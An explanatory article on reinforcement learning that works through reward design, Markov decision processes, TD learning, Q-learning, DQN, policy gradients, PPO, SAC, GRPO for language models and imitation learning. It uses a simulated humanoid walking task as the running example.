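# Reinforcement learning from a scalar reward: trial-and-error control, reward specification and the need for simulators

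## Learning from a number instead of from correct answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, a separate calculation scores the result with a single number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Because the program learns from the reward, nobody has to supply the correct action. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, lists AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players and the second phase of ChatGPT's training among the method's best-known results.

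Another major use is robots that walk on two legs. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (Atwi, Roux and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant approach to humanoid walking, alongside controllers that plan ahead with a mathematical model of the robot. Walking is also a good example to use throughout because it is easy to picture and very hard to write down as instructions. The version used here is the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated robot with a torso, two arms and two legs that has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. It comes with an open-source library, which *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents as a standard interface between training algorithms and tasks.

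### Labels and scores

Most machine learning research concerns supervised learning, in which every input in the training data comes with its correct output. A photograph of a bird, for example, comes with the label "bird". The program produces its own output, and a learning rule corrects the program based on the difference between that output and the label. If training works, the program also gives correct answers for photographs outside the training data.

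To train the Humanoid this way, someone would have to pair each position of the body with the 17 correct torques (turning forces at the joints). The robot needs a new set every 0.015 seconds, so a 15-second attempt requires 17,000 correct numbers. Even people who walk well don't know what torques their own joints produce. The data would also have to cover stumbles and half-falls, which happen constantly to a beginner but almost never to a good walker, the obvious person to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) make the general point that in interactive problems it is often impractical to obtain examples that are both correct and representative of every situation the learner will face.

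Scoring an attempt is much easier. A few lines of code can measure how far the robot moved and whether it is still upright. Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a draft course chapter, compares this kind of feedback to a school grade, which goes up when the student does well but isn't enough to work out the answer to an exam question.

Sutton and Barto call a correct answer "instructive" feedback and a score "evaluative" feedback. The correct torque for the left knee is the same whatever torque the program applied, whereas the score depends entirely on what the program did. If the program sets the knee to 0.10 when 0.25 would have been best, a label of 0.25 gives the size and direction of the error, and 16 more labels do the same for the other joints. A reward of 6.1 gives neither, and it covers all 17 torques at once. To find out whether 6.1 is the best score available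 from that position or a rather poor one, the program has to try other torques.

### The parts of the problem

The learner that chooses the actions is the agent, and everything that responds to those actions is the environment. Sutton and Barto assign anything the agent cannot change at will to the environment, so the robot's motors, joints and sensors are part of the environment, and the agent is only the program that makes the decisions. The calculation of the reward is also outside the agent, because it defines the task.

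The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment. The Humanoid's agent receives 348 numbers that describe it: 22 positions, 23 velocities, and 303 other quantities, such as the inertia of each body part and the forces acting on it. An action is one choice by the agent, here a list of 17 torques, each between −0.4 and 0.4. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. Training changes the policy but not the robot's body.

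After each action comes the reward. For the Humanoid it has four terms:

reward = 5 (while upright) + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques) − a penalty for violent contact

At a speed of one metre per second, with every torque at 0.2, the reward before the contact penalty is 5 + 1.25 − 0.068, or about 6.18.

An environment step is one action and the environment's response, and researchers count experience in these steps. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The Humanoid's episodes end after 1,000 steps, or sooner if its torso is no longer between one and two metres high, which normally means it has fallen. The robot then starts again from a standing position with a little random variation.

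All of this happens inside a simulator, a program that computes how the environment would respond to each action. The simulator uses the current positions and velocities and the 17 torques to calculate where every limb will be 0.015 seconds later.

On physical robots the action is often a target angle for each joint instead of a torque. The policy in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sends 29 such targets to a Unitree G1 humanoid 50 times a second. A much simpler controller, running 200 times a second, turns each target into a torque:

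τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇

Here a is the target, q is the joint's current angle, q̇ is the speed at which it is turning, and the constants K_p and K_d set stiffness and damping. The motor pushes a joint strongly when it is far from its target and brakes it when it is already moving fast. Atwi and colleagues use the same arrangement, also at 50 decisions a second, for the 12 joints a Unitree H1-2 needs to walk.

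### Markov decision processes

The mathematical framework for this setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability p(s′, r | s, a) that the environment moves to state s′ and yields reward r. The same action in the same state can therefore have different outcomes. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent takes action 2 in state 65, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. Two steps later it is back in state 65 and takes action 2 again, but receives 5 and lands in state 44. They do assume that the probabilities themselves stay fixed.

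"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, so the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A list of joint angles would not meet this condition, because a leg swinging forward and a leg swinging back can pass through the same angles. Including the joint velocities removes the ambiguity.

Real robots rarely meet the condition in full. The controller of Atwi and colleagues receives 45 numbers, including the robot's target walking speed but not its actual speed. A problem is "partially observable" when the agent observes only part of the state, and a common remedy is to let the policy use some history. The falling policy for the G1, for instance, receives extra information about the robot during training and, once deployed, estimates it from the last ten steps of observations.

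### Adding up the rewards

The agent's objective is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over time. In most formulations later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen under its policy.

A short sum shows what discounting does. Suppose that the robot can lunge forward, which earns 8 and then 7 and ends in a fall, or can take a steady stride, which earns 6 on each of four steps. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

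lunge: 8 + 0.9 × 7 = 14.3

steady stride: 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 6 ≈ 20.6

The steady stride is clearly better, although the lunge has the higher first reward. With γ = 0.5, the lunge is slightly better, by 11.5 to 11.25. The discount factor is therefore part of the definition of the task. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a small environment with three routes. The first route is best if only the next five steps count, the second under discounting with γ = 0.9, and the third if the aim is the highest long-run average reward.

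How far ahead an agent looks with a given γ also depends on how fast it acts. At 67 steps a second, γ = 0.9 shrinks a reward one second away to less than a thousandth of its value, so a fall a second from now would barely affect the total. With γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps about half its value. Kaelbling and colleagues mention several ways to interpret γ, including as an interest rate and as the probability of surviving another step. Mathematically, it also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 6 on every step forever adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

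### Trial and error, and rewards that come late

Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning which actions to take in which situations "to maximize a numerical reward signal". They consider trial-and-error search and delayed reward its two most important features.

Standard theory assumes that the agent knows everything about the Markov decision process, as ACM points out, so the agent could in principle calculate a good policy without acting. Reinforcement learning allows both the environment and the rewards to be unknown, so the agent has to find out by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Even knowing the rules does not always help much. Sutton and Barto give the example of Rubik's Cube, which a person may understand completely and still be unable to solve.

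Delayed consequences make the results of the search hard to interpret. Suppose the Humanoid puts a foot down badly at step 380 and hits the floor at step 400. Between those steps the agent chose 340 torques, many of them sensible attempts to recover, and the rewards may have looked normal until near the end. After the fall, the agent loses the 5 points for staying upright on each of the 600 remaining steps, or 3,000 points in all, but it can't tell from that loss that the mistake was at step 380. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961: how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. Sutton and Barto regard all the methods in their book as, in a sense, attempts to solve it.

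Trial and error also poses a dilemma that ordinary supervised learning does not. To collect reward, the agent should repeat the actions that have worked well so far (exploitation), but to find better ones it has to try actions whose reward it does not know (exploration). Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a room of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and a player who has a fixed number of pulls. A player who settles on the first decent machine may miss a better one, but continuing to sample wastes pulls on bad machines. Exploration is more valuable the longer the game lasts. A robot that has found a safe shuffle faces a similar choice, since a proper stride might earn more reward but the robot will fall while learning it. One simple compromise is to take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action that currently looks best.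 There is no general solution, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still describes the trade-off as a crucial open problem.

### Origins

Sutton and Barto trace the field mainly to two lines of work that for decades had little to do with each other. The older one began with the study of animals. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the Law of Effect, which says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine based on the same principle. It would make random choices provisionally, cancel them after a "pain" signal and make them permanent after a "pleasure" signal. Twenty years later Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had a program learn to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when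 the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

The other line was optimal control, the engineering problem of steering a system to maximise some measure of its behaviour over time. In the 1950s Richard Bellman showed how to break this problem into single steps. His equation relates the value of a state, meaning the return expected from it, to the values of the states that can follow it. Bellman called the methods for solving this equation dynamic programming, and in 1957 he also introduced the Markov decision process in the form described above. These methods normally need a complete model of the system, and the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The Humanoid, for example, has 45 positions and velocities, so a table of states would need 10⁴⁵ entries even if each variable could take only ten values.

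Interest in trial-and-error learning faded in the 1960s and 1970s, partly, in Sutton and Barto's account, because many researchers confused it with supervised learning. Interest revived in the early 1980s, when Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton began to treat reinforcement learning as a general problem and to describe it mathematically with Markov decision processes. They developed learning rules based on the difference between successive predictions, and in 1989 Chris Watkins fully joined this work to Bellman's with a method called Q-learning. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, which has produced most of its well-known applications. Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for their contributions to reinforcement learning.

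### Two difficulties

Anyone who uses the framework has two hard jobs, and the first is to state the goal as a number. The Humanoid is supposed to walk as fast as possible, but its reward includes 5 points a step for staying upright. Ignoring penalties, a robot that stands still for a full episode collects 5,000 points, and one that walks at a metre per second collects 6,250. Standing still therefore earns 80% as much as walking at that speed, which was presumably not intended.

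The second is to gather enough experience. Atwi and colleagues trained their walking policy on roughly 300 million environment steps. At 50 steps a second, a single physical robot would have to walk continuously for about 69 days to collect that many, not counting time for repairs or getting up after a fall. They instead used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, each of which needed only about 24 minutes of simulated walking.

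## How reward changes behaviour

A reward changes behaviour only through a learning rule, which uses it to update the policy. There are two main families of rules. Value-learning methods estimate the return from each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable if a high return followed it. Most algorithms that now train robots combine the two.

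### The Bellman equation

The return from a state consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Bellman's equation therefore gives the value of a state, or its expected return under a given policy, as

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The first sum runs over actions and the second over possible next states and rewards, so the right-hand side is an average of r + γ v(s′) over everything that might happen next.

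To choose between actions, the agent needs a value for each action and not just for each state. For the best possible policy, these action values satisfy a slightly different equation:

q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ max q∗(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, because the best policy will take the best of them. As Sutton and Barto point out, an agent that knew q∗ would not have to look ahead. It could pick the available action with the highest q∗ value, since these values already account for all later consequences.

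For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor and can move left or right. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right out of cell 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 1 from cell 3, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from cell 1. Moving left from cell 3 is worth only 0.81, because the agent then has to walk back.

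This calculation requires knowing where each move leads and what it earns. An agent that doesn't know has to estimate the values from experience.

### Temporal-difference learning

The obvious way to estimate a value is to finish the episode, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. Methods of this kind are called Monte Carlo methods. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the end. After each step it compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, which consists of the reward that just arrived and the estimated value of the new state:

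δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ

The difference δ is the TD error, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Sutton and Barto compare this to driving home from work. A driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes is stuck in traffic and expects it to take another 25. The driver can revise the original estimate towards 50 minutes without waiting to get home.

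Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it can make better use of limited data. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an observer has seen state B eight times, followed by a return of 1 six times and 0 twice. State A has occurred only once, when it led to B and a return of 0. A Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, the only return observed from A. With repeated passes over the same data, TD learning gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B's estimated value is 0.75. If the process is Markov, 0.75 is the better prediction.

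### Q-learning and the corridor

Q-learning applies the same idea to action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose that all the estimates for the corridor start at zero, that α = 0.5 and that the agent walks straight to the exit in every episode. In the first episode, the moves from cells 1 and 2 earn nothing and lead to cells with an estimated value of zero, so their estimates don't change. The move out of cell 3 earns 1, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from cell 2 earns nothing but now leads to a cell with an estimated value of 0.5, so the move's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

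| Episodes completed | Right from cell 1 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Credit for the reward moves backwards by one cell per episode. By the third episode, the agent's estimates favour moving right in cell 1, two moves before any reward arrives. The process is slow. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the estimate for the first cell would stay at zero until the thousandth episode.

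A Monte Carlo update would set the three cells to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single episode. But in most tasks the full return depends on chance at every later step, so Monte Carlo estimates are noisy. Many algorithms compromise by counting several real rewards before they bootstrap. On four small test problems in Sutton and Barto's book, performance was generally best somewhere between the two extremes.

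If the values are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to q∗ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The policy that gathers the experience doesn't matter much, because the update uses the maximum value over the next actions, regardless of which one the agent takes. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, whereas an on-policy method learns only from the current policy's own attempts.

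Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, an on-policy relative, with a walk along a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off, and it moves at random 10% of the time to explore. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random moves sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the risk of a random move. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the random moves gradually stopped, both methods would end up on the shortest path.

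### Deep Q-networks

A table doesn't work for a task with 45 continuous positions and velocities, or for one in which the agent sees a screen. A neural network can replace it, because training on one state also changes the estimates for similar states. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play seven Atari video games. Its input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and its outputs estimated the value of each of the 4 to 18 available actions. Training reduced the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). With the same settings for every game, DQN did better than all earlier methods on six of the seven games and better than an expert human player on three.

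Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable. DQN's main remedy was a replay buffer, which stored the most recent million frames of experience. For each update, the algorithm drew 32 stored transitions at random. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for this. Each transition can be used in many updates, so the algorithm wastes less experience. Random sampling also avoids training on long runs of consecutive screens, which are nearly identical. The buffer also weakens a feedback loop between the policy and its data. If the current policy mostly moves left, most new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and a small change in the value estimates can suddenly shift all of it to the right. The algorithm can learn from transitions generated by older versions of the policy only because Q-learning is off-policy.

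Training can also be unstable because the network calculates its own targets. Each update to the weights can also change the number the network is supposed to match, whereas in supervised learning the label for a photograph stays the same throughout training. A later version of DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015 and ran on 49 games, added a target network, a copy of the Q-network used to calculate the targets. The copy's weights stay fixed for many updates before the algorithm replaces them with the Q-network's current weights.

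### Why bootstrapping with a network can diverge

Sutton and Barto explain the underlying problem with an example that has one weight, w. The estimated value of one state is w, and the estimated value of the next is 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0, but suppose it starts at 10. With γ = 0.99, the TD error on the move between them is 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 10.98. This also raises the estimate for the next state to 21.96, so the error on the same move increases to 10.76. After 100 such updates, w is about 115,000.

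An on-policy agent would avoid this because it also has to leave the second state. That move earns no reward that would justify an estimate of 2w, so its update would lower the weight again. Off-policy data, however, may contain the first move many times without the second.

An algorithm can diverge when it combines function approximation (a network or formula in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad" and note that any two are safe without the third. In a seven-state example by Leemon Baird, the formula could represent the correct values exactly, yet its weights grow without limit however small the step size is.

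DQN has all three ingredients. The replay buffer and the target network make runaway growth less likely, but they remove none of the ingredients, so there is no general guarantee against it. Still, as of 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged when the agent gathered its data by mostly taking the action with the highest estimate.

### Policy gradients

DQN also needs a separate output for every action, which suits a joystick but not a robot. Even if each of the Humanoid's 17 torques had only three settings, DQN would need about 129 million outputs. A policy network can avoid this by outputting a probability distribution from which the agent draws the torques.

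A policy of this kind can also benefit from being random. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent can't tell the cells of a short corridor apart, and left and right are swapped in one of them. An agent that nearly always moves right needs more than 44 steps on average to get out, and one that nearly always moves left needs more than 82. Moving right with probability 0.59 reduces the average to about 11.6. A value-learning method that usually takes the action with the highest estimate can't represent that policy.

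Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network. The aim is to find the gradient of the expected return, which is the direction in which a small change to θ increases it fastest. If x is a complete episode, P(x) its probability under the current policy and G(x) its return, then the expected return is

J(θ) = Σ P(x) G(x)

The sum covers every episode that could happen, so the agent can't calculate it or its gradient directly. The log-derivative trick gets around this. The gradient of log P(x) is ∇P(x) / P(x), which means that ∇P(x) can be written as P(x) ∇log P(x). Therefore

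∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(x) G(x) = Σ P(x) [G(x) ∇log P(x)]

The right-hand side is now an average over episodes, weighted by how often they occur. The agent can estimate it by running some episodes and averaging the quantity in brackets.

The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ:

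∇log P(x) = ∇log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + ...

The agent therefore doesn't need a model of the environment. It also doesn't need the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from any calculation, including a yes-or-no test of whether the robot has fallen.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies this result after each episode. For every step t it makes the update

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

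Gₜ counts only the rewards that came after the action, since the action can't have influenced earlier ones. The gradient of the logarithm points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and the return determines the size of the step. This gradient includes a division by the action's probability, which corrects for how often the policy takes that action. An action taken 90% of the time gets nine times as many updates as one taken 10% of the time, and without the division the policy could come to favour it for that reason alone.

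For a joint torque, the network usually outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the agent draws a torque at random from that curve. This lets the agent try torques other than its current best guess. Suppose the centre for the left knee is 0.10 and the agent draws 0.15. If the result is better than usual, the update moves the centre towards 0.15, and if it is worse, the update moves the centre away.

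### Why a baseline helps

Plain REINFORCE has no standard for judging whether a reward is better than usual. For example, suppose a task has a single decision between two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 11. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses the better action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function. At θ = 0, it chooses both actions equally often, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one.

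With a step size of 1, an agent that tries the better action changes θ by 11 × 0.5 = +5.5. If it tries the worse action, it changes θ by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average of the two is +0.25, which is the correct gradient, but each individual step is far larger. If the agent happens to try the worse action first, θ falls to −5 and the agent then chooses the better action less than 1% of the time. This is hard to correct, because each further try of the worse action earns 10 and makes that action slightly more probable.

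If we subtract a baseline of 10.5 from the reward before each update, the better action gives (11 − 10.5) × 0.5 = +0.25, and the worse one gives (10 − 10.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25.

| | Step after the action worth 10 | Step after the action worth 11 | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | −5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| Baseline of 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Whichever action the agent tries, the probability of the better one rises from 50% to about 56%.

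A baseline b that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average step unchanged. It contributes b × Σ ∇π(a | s) to the average, and since the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero. The baseline does change how noisy the steps are, and less noise allows larger steps. In Sutton and Barto's test on the corridor with swapped actions, REINFORCE learned much faster with a baseline, using a policy step size 16 times as large as the best one without it.

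### Actors and critics

A fixed baseline of 10.5 is fine for a single decision, but the expected return is very different for a robot in mid-stride than for one that is toppling over. A natural baseline is therefore the value of the current state, which a second network can learn. The return minus this baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

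Actor-critic methods go further and use the value network for bootstrapping as well. The policy is the actor and the value network is the critic. In the simplest version, the TD error replaces the full return:

θ ← θ + α δ ∇log π(a | s)

This partly solves the credit-assignment problem. Suppose the Humanoid that puts a foot down badly at step 380 and hits the floor at step 400 earns about 6 points a step. With γ = 0.99, a robot that can keep walking indefinitely has a value of 6 / (1 − 0.99) = 600, whereas one that will fall in 20 steps has a value of about 109. If the critic can recognise a stumble, the TD error at step 380 is 6 + 0.99 × 109 − 600, which is about −486. The penalty therefore comes at the bad step, 20 steps before the fall, and the sensible attempts to recover get little or none of it.

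The drawback is that the actor now depends on the critic's accuracy. A critic that overlooks the stumble gives the wrong step the blame. A common compromise, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards with shrinking weights:

A = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + ...

With λ = 0 only the first TD error counts, so the estimate relies heavily on the critic. With λ = 1 the intermediate value estimates cancel out, which leaves the observed return minus the baseline. Setting λ between 0 and 1 balances the critic's errors against the noise in the return.

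### Proximal policy optimisation

The gradient formula assumes that the data come from the current policy, so strictly a batch of experience can be used for only one update, which is wasteful. But taking many steps on the same batch often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), prevents this by limiting how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, but it requires a more complicated calculation.

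Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler solution, known as PPO. For each action in the batch, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. At the start of an update ρ is 1. PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces anything below 0.8 with 0.8 and anything above 1.2 with 1.2.

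Suppose an action had a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of +2. Raising its probability to 0.24 makes ρ = 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it further, to 0.30, would make the unclipped term 3.0, but the clipped term would stay at 2.4, and the objective is the smaller of the two. Raising the probability beyond 0.24 therefore doesn't increase the objective for that action in this batch. If the advantage is −2, lowering the probability stops improving the objective once ρ falls to 0.8.

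Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If updates for other actions have raised the probability of a bad action to 0.30, the unclipped term is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still changes with ρ, so the algorithm can lower the probability again.

PPO alternates between running many copies of the current policy in parallel for a fixed number of steps and making several passes over the resulting batch, which it then discards. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated control tasks, with a million steps of training on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 gave an average of 0.82, and the best version with a penalty on policy change instead of clipping gave 0.74. With neither,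 the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, because that version scored very badly on one task.

The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games. But by the end of training, ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses old experience, was ahead in 28 games and PPO in 19.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating clipping as a safety guarantee, because clipping removes the incentive to move ρ beyond the limits but doesn't stop ρ from going there. All the actions share one network, so an update for one action can push ρ for another action past 1.2.

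### Soft actor-critic and the choice for robots

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps old experience in a replay buffer, as DQN does, but its actor can output continuous torques. The critic estimates action values, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values. Many versions train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. This counteracts a bias in value learning, since the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

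SAC also changes the objective. At each step the agent maximises

reward + temperature × entropy

Entropy measures how random the policy's choice is. For two equally likely actions it is 0.69, and for a 99-to-1 split it is 0.06. In the task with actions worth 10 and 11, the best policy chooses the better action 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The agent therefore keeps trying alternatives that look nearly as good and drops those that look much worse. SAC usually adjusts the temperature automatically during training.

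PPO is still the usual choice for robots. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for policies that train in simulation and then run on physical machines, and note that many popular training frameworks support only PPO. It is popular mainly because it is easy to run with thousands of simulated robots in parallel, which produce new data so quickly that throwing away each batch matters little.

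That advantage shrinks when the simulation is slow, for example on rough ground. Seo and colleagues used tuned versions of SAC and of TD3, a similar off-policy method that explores by adding noise to a fixed choice of action. Both learned humanoid walking within 15 minutes on one graphics card, well ahead of PPO, largely because they could reuse their data. An earlier version of SAC had been unstable at this scale, and Seo and colleagues found that averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one.

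### GRPO and the choice for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

PPO can train such a model, usually with a learned value function, or critic, to estimate the advantages, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The critic adds substantial compute because it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so training involves a second large language model. It is also hard to train, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) attributes to the critic having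 to predict the outcome at every token when usually only the last one receives a score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, gives the example of four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token in a correct attempt more probable and every token in a wrong one less probable. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage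 is zero and the group provides no information about what to change.

The rest of GRPO comes largely from PPO. It uses the same clipped ratio and normally adds a penalty for diverging too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

Groups of attempts suit language models because a prompt is easy to repeat exactly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with robotics, where trying several actions from the same state is much less natural. A physical robot can't return to the exact moment it began to stumble. A simulator could restore that moment, but computing a baseline for each state would require a new group of attempts at each of an episode's 1,000 steps. For a robot, a critic that estimates the value of any state requires fewer computing resources. For a language model with one reward per answer, generating a handful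 of extra answers usually requires fewer resources than a critic. GRPO and its variants are now widely used, particularly on tasks where a program can check the result.

Removing the critic makes credit assignment cruder. In the standard version, all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training on a correct answer that includes a pointless detour reinforces the detour too. This matters more when the model takes many separate actions before it answers, such as a series of web searches. *CriticSearch* (2025) brings back a critic for such cases to judge the individual steps in retrospect.

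## Turning a goal into a reward function

Q-learning, PPO and the other learning rules require a reward function, which somebody has to write. A designer might prefer to show the agent what to do instead.

### Copying an expert

Nobody can list the correct torques for the Humanoid, but a designer can record an expert, such as a person steering a robot by remote control. The designer then trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. This method, called behaviour cloning, is the simplest kind of imitation learning and requires no reward or exploration. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example of a task that is simple to demonstrate but can be hard to score.

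Copying an expert limits how good the policy can become. Training rewards agreement with the expert, so an action better than the expert's counts as an error. A program that copied the best human Go player perfectly would play only as well as that player.

Small errors also lead to larger ones. After a mistake, the policy may be in a state that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that on average the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Then over T steps

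cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra loss can be as high as 10, out of a possible 100. Because ε is an average over the 100 steps, the policy could err with probability 0.1 on the first step and never afterwards. If a wrong first step ruins the whole attempt, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly and any of them ruins the rest of the attempt, the expected loss is about 5. For a Humanoid episode of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, which is the maximum possible loss, so it guarantees nothing about a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

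### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data in the states that the copy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
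3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. ε measures errors in the states that the learner's own policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1, and for the same ε and T the main term is 0.1 instead of 10. If a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

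Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. The expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program, which can supply actions for any number of game states. A human expert could not supply the torques for a falling robot in the same way.

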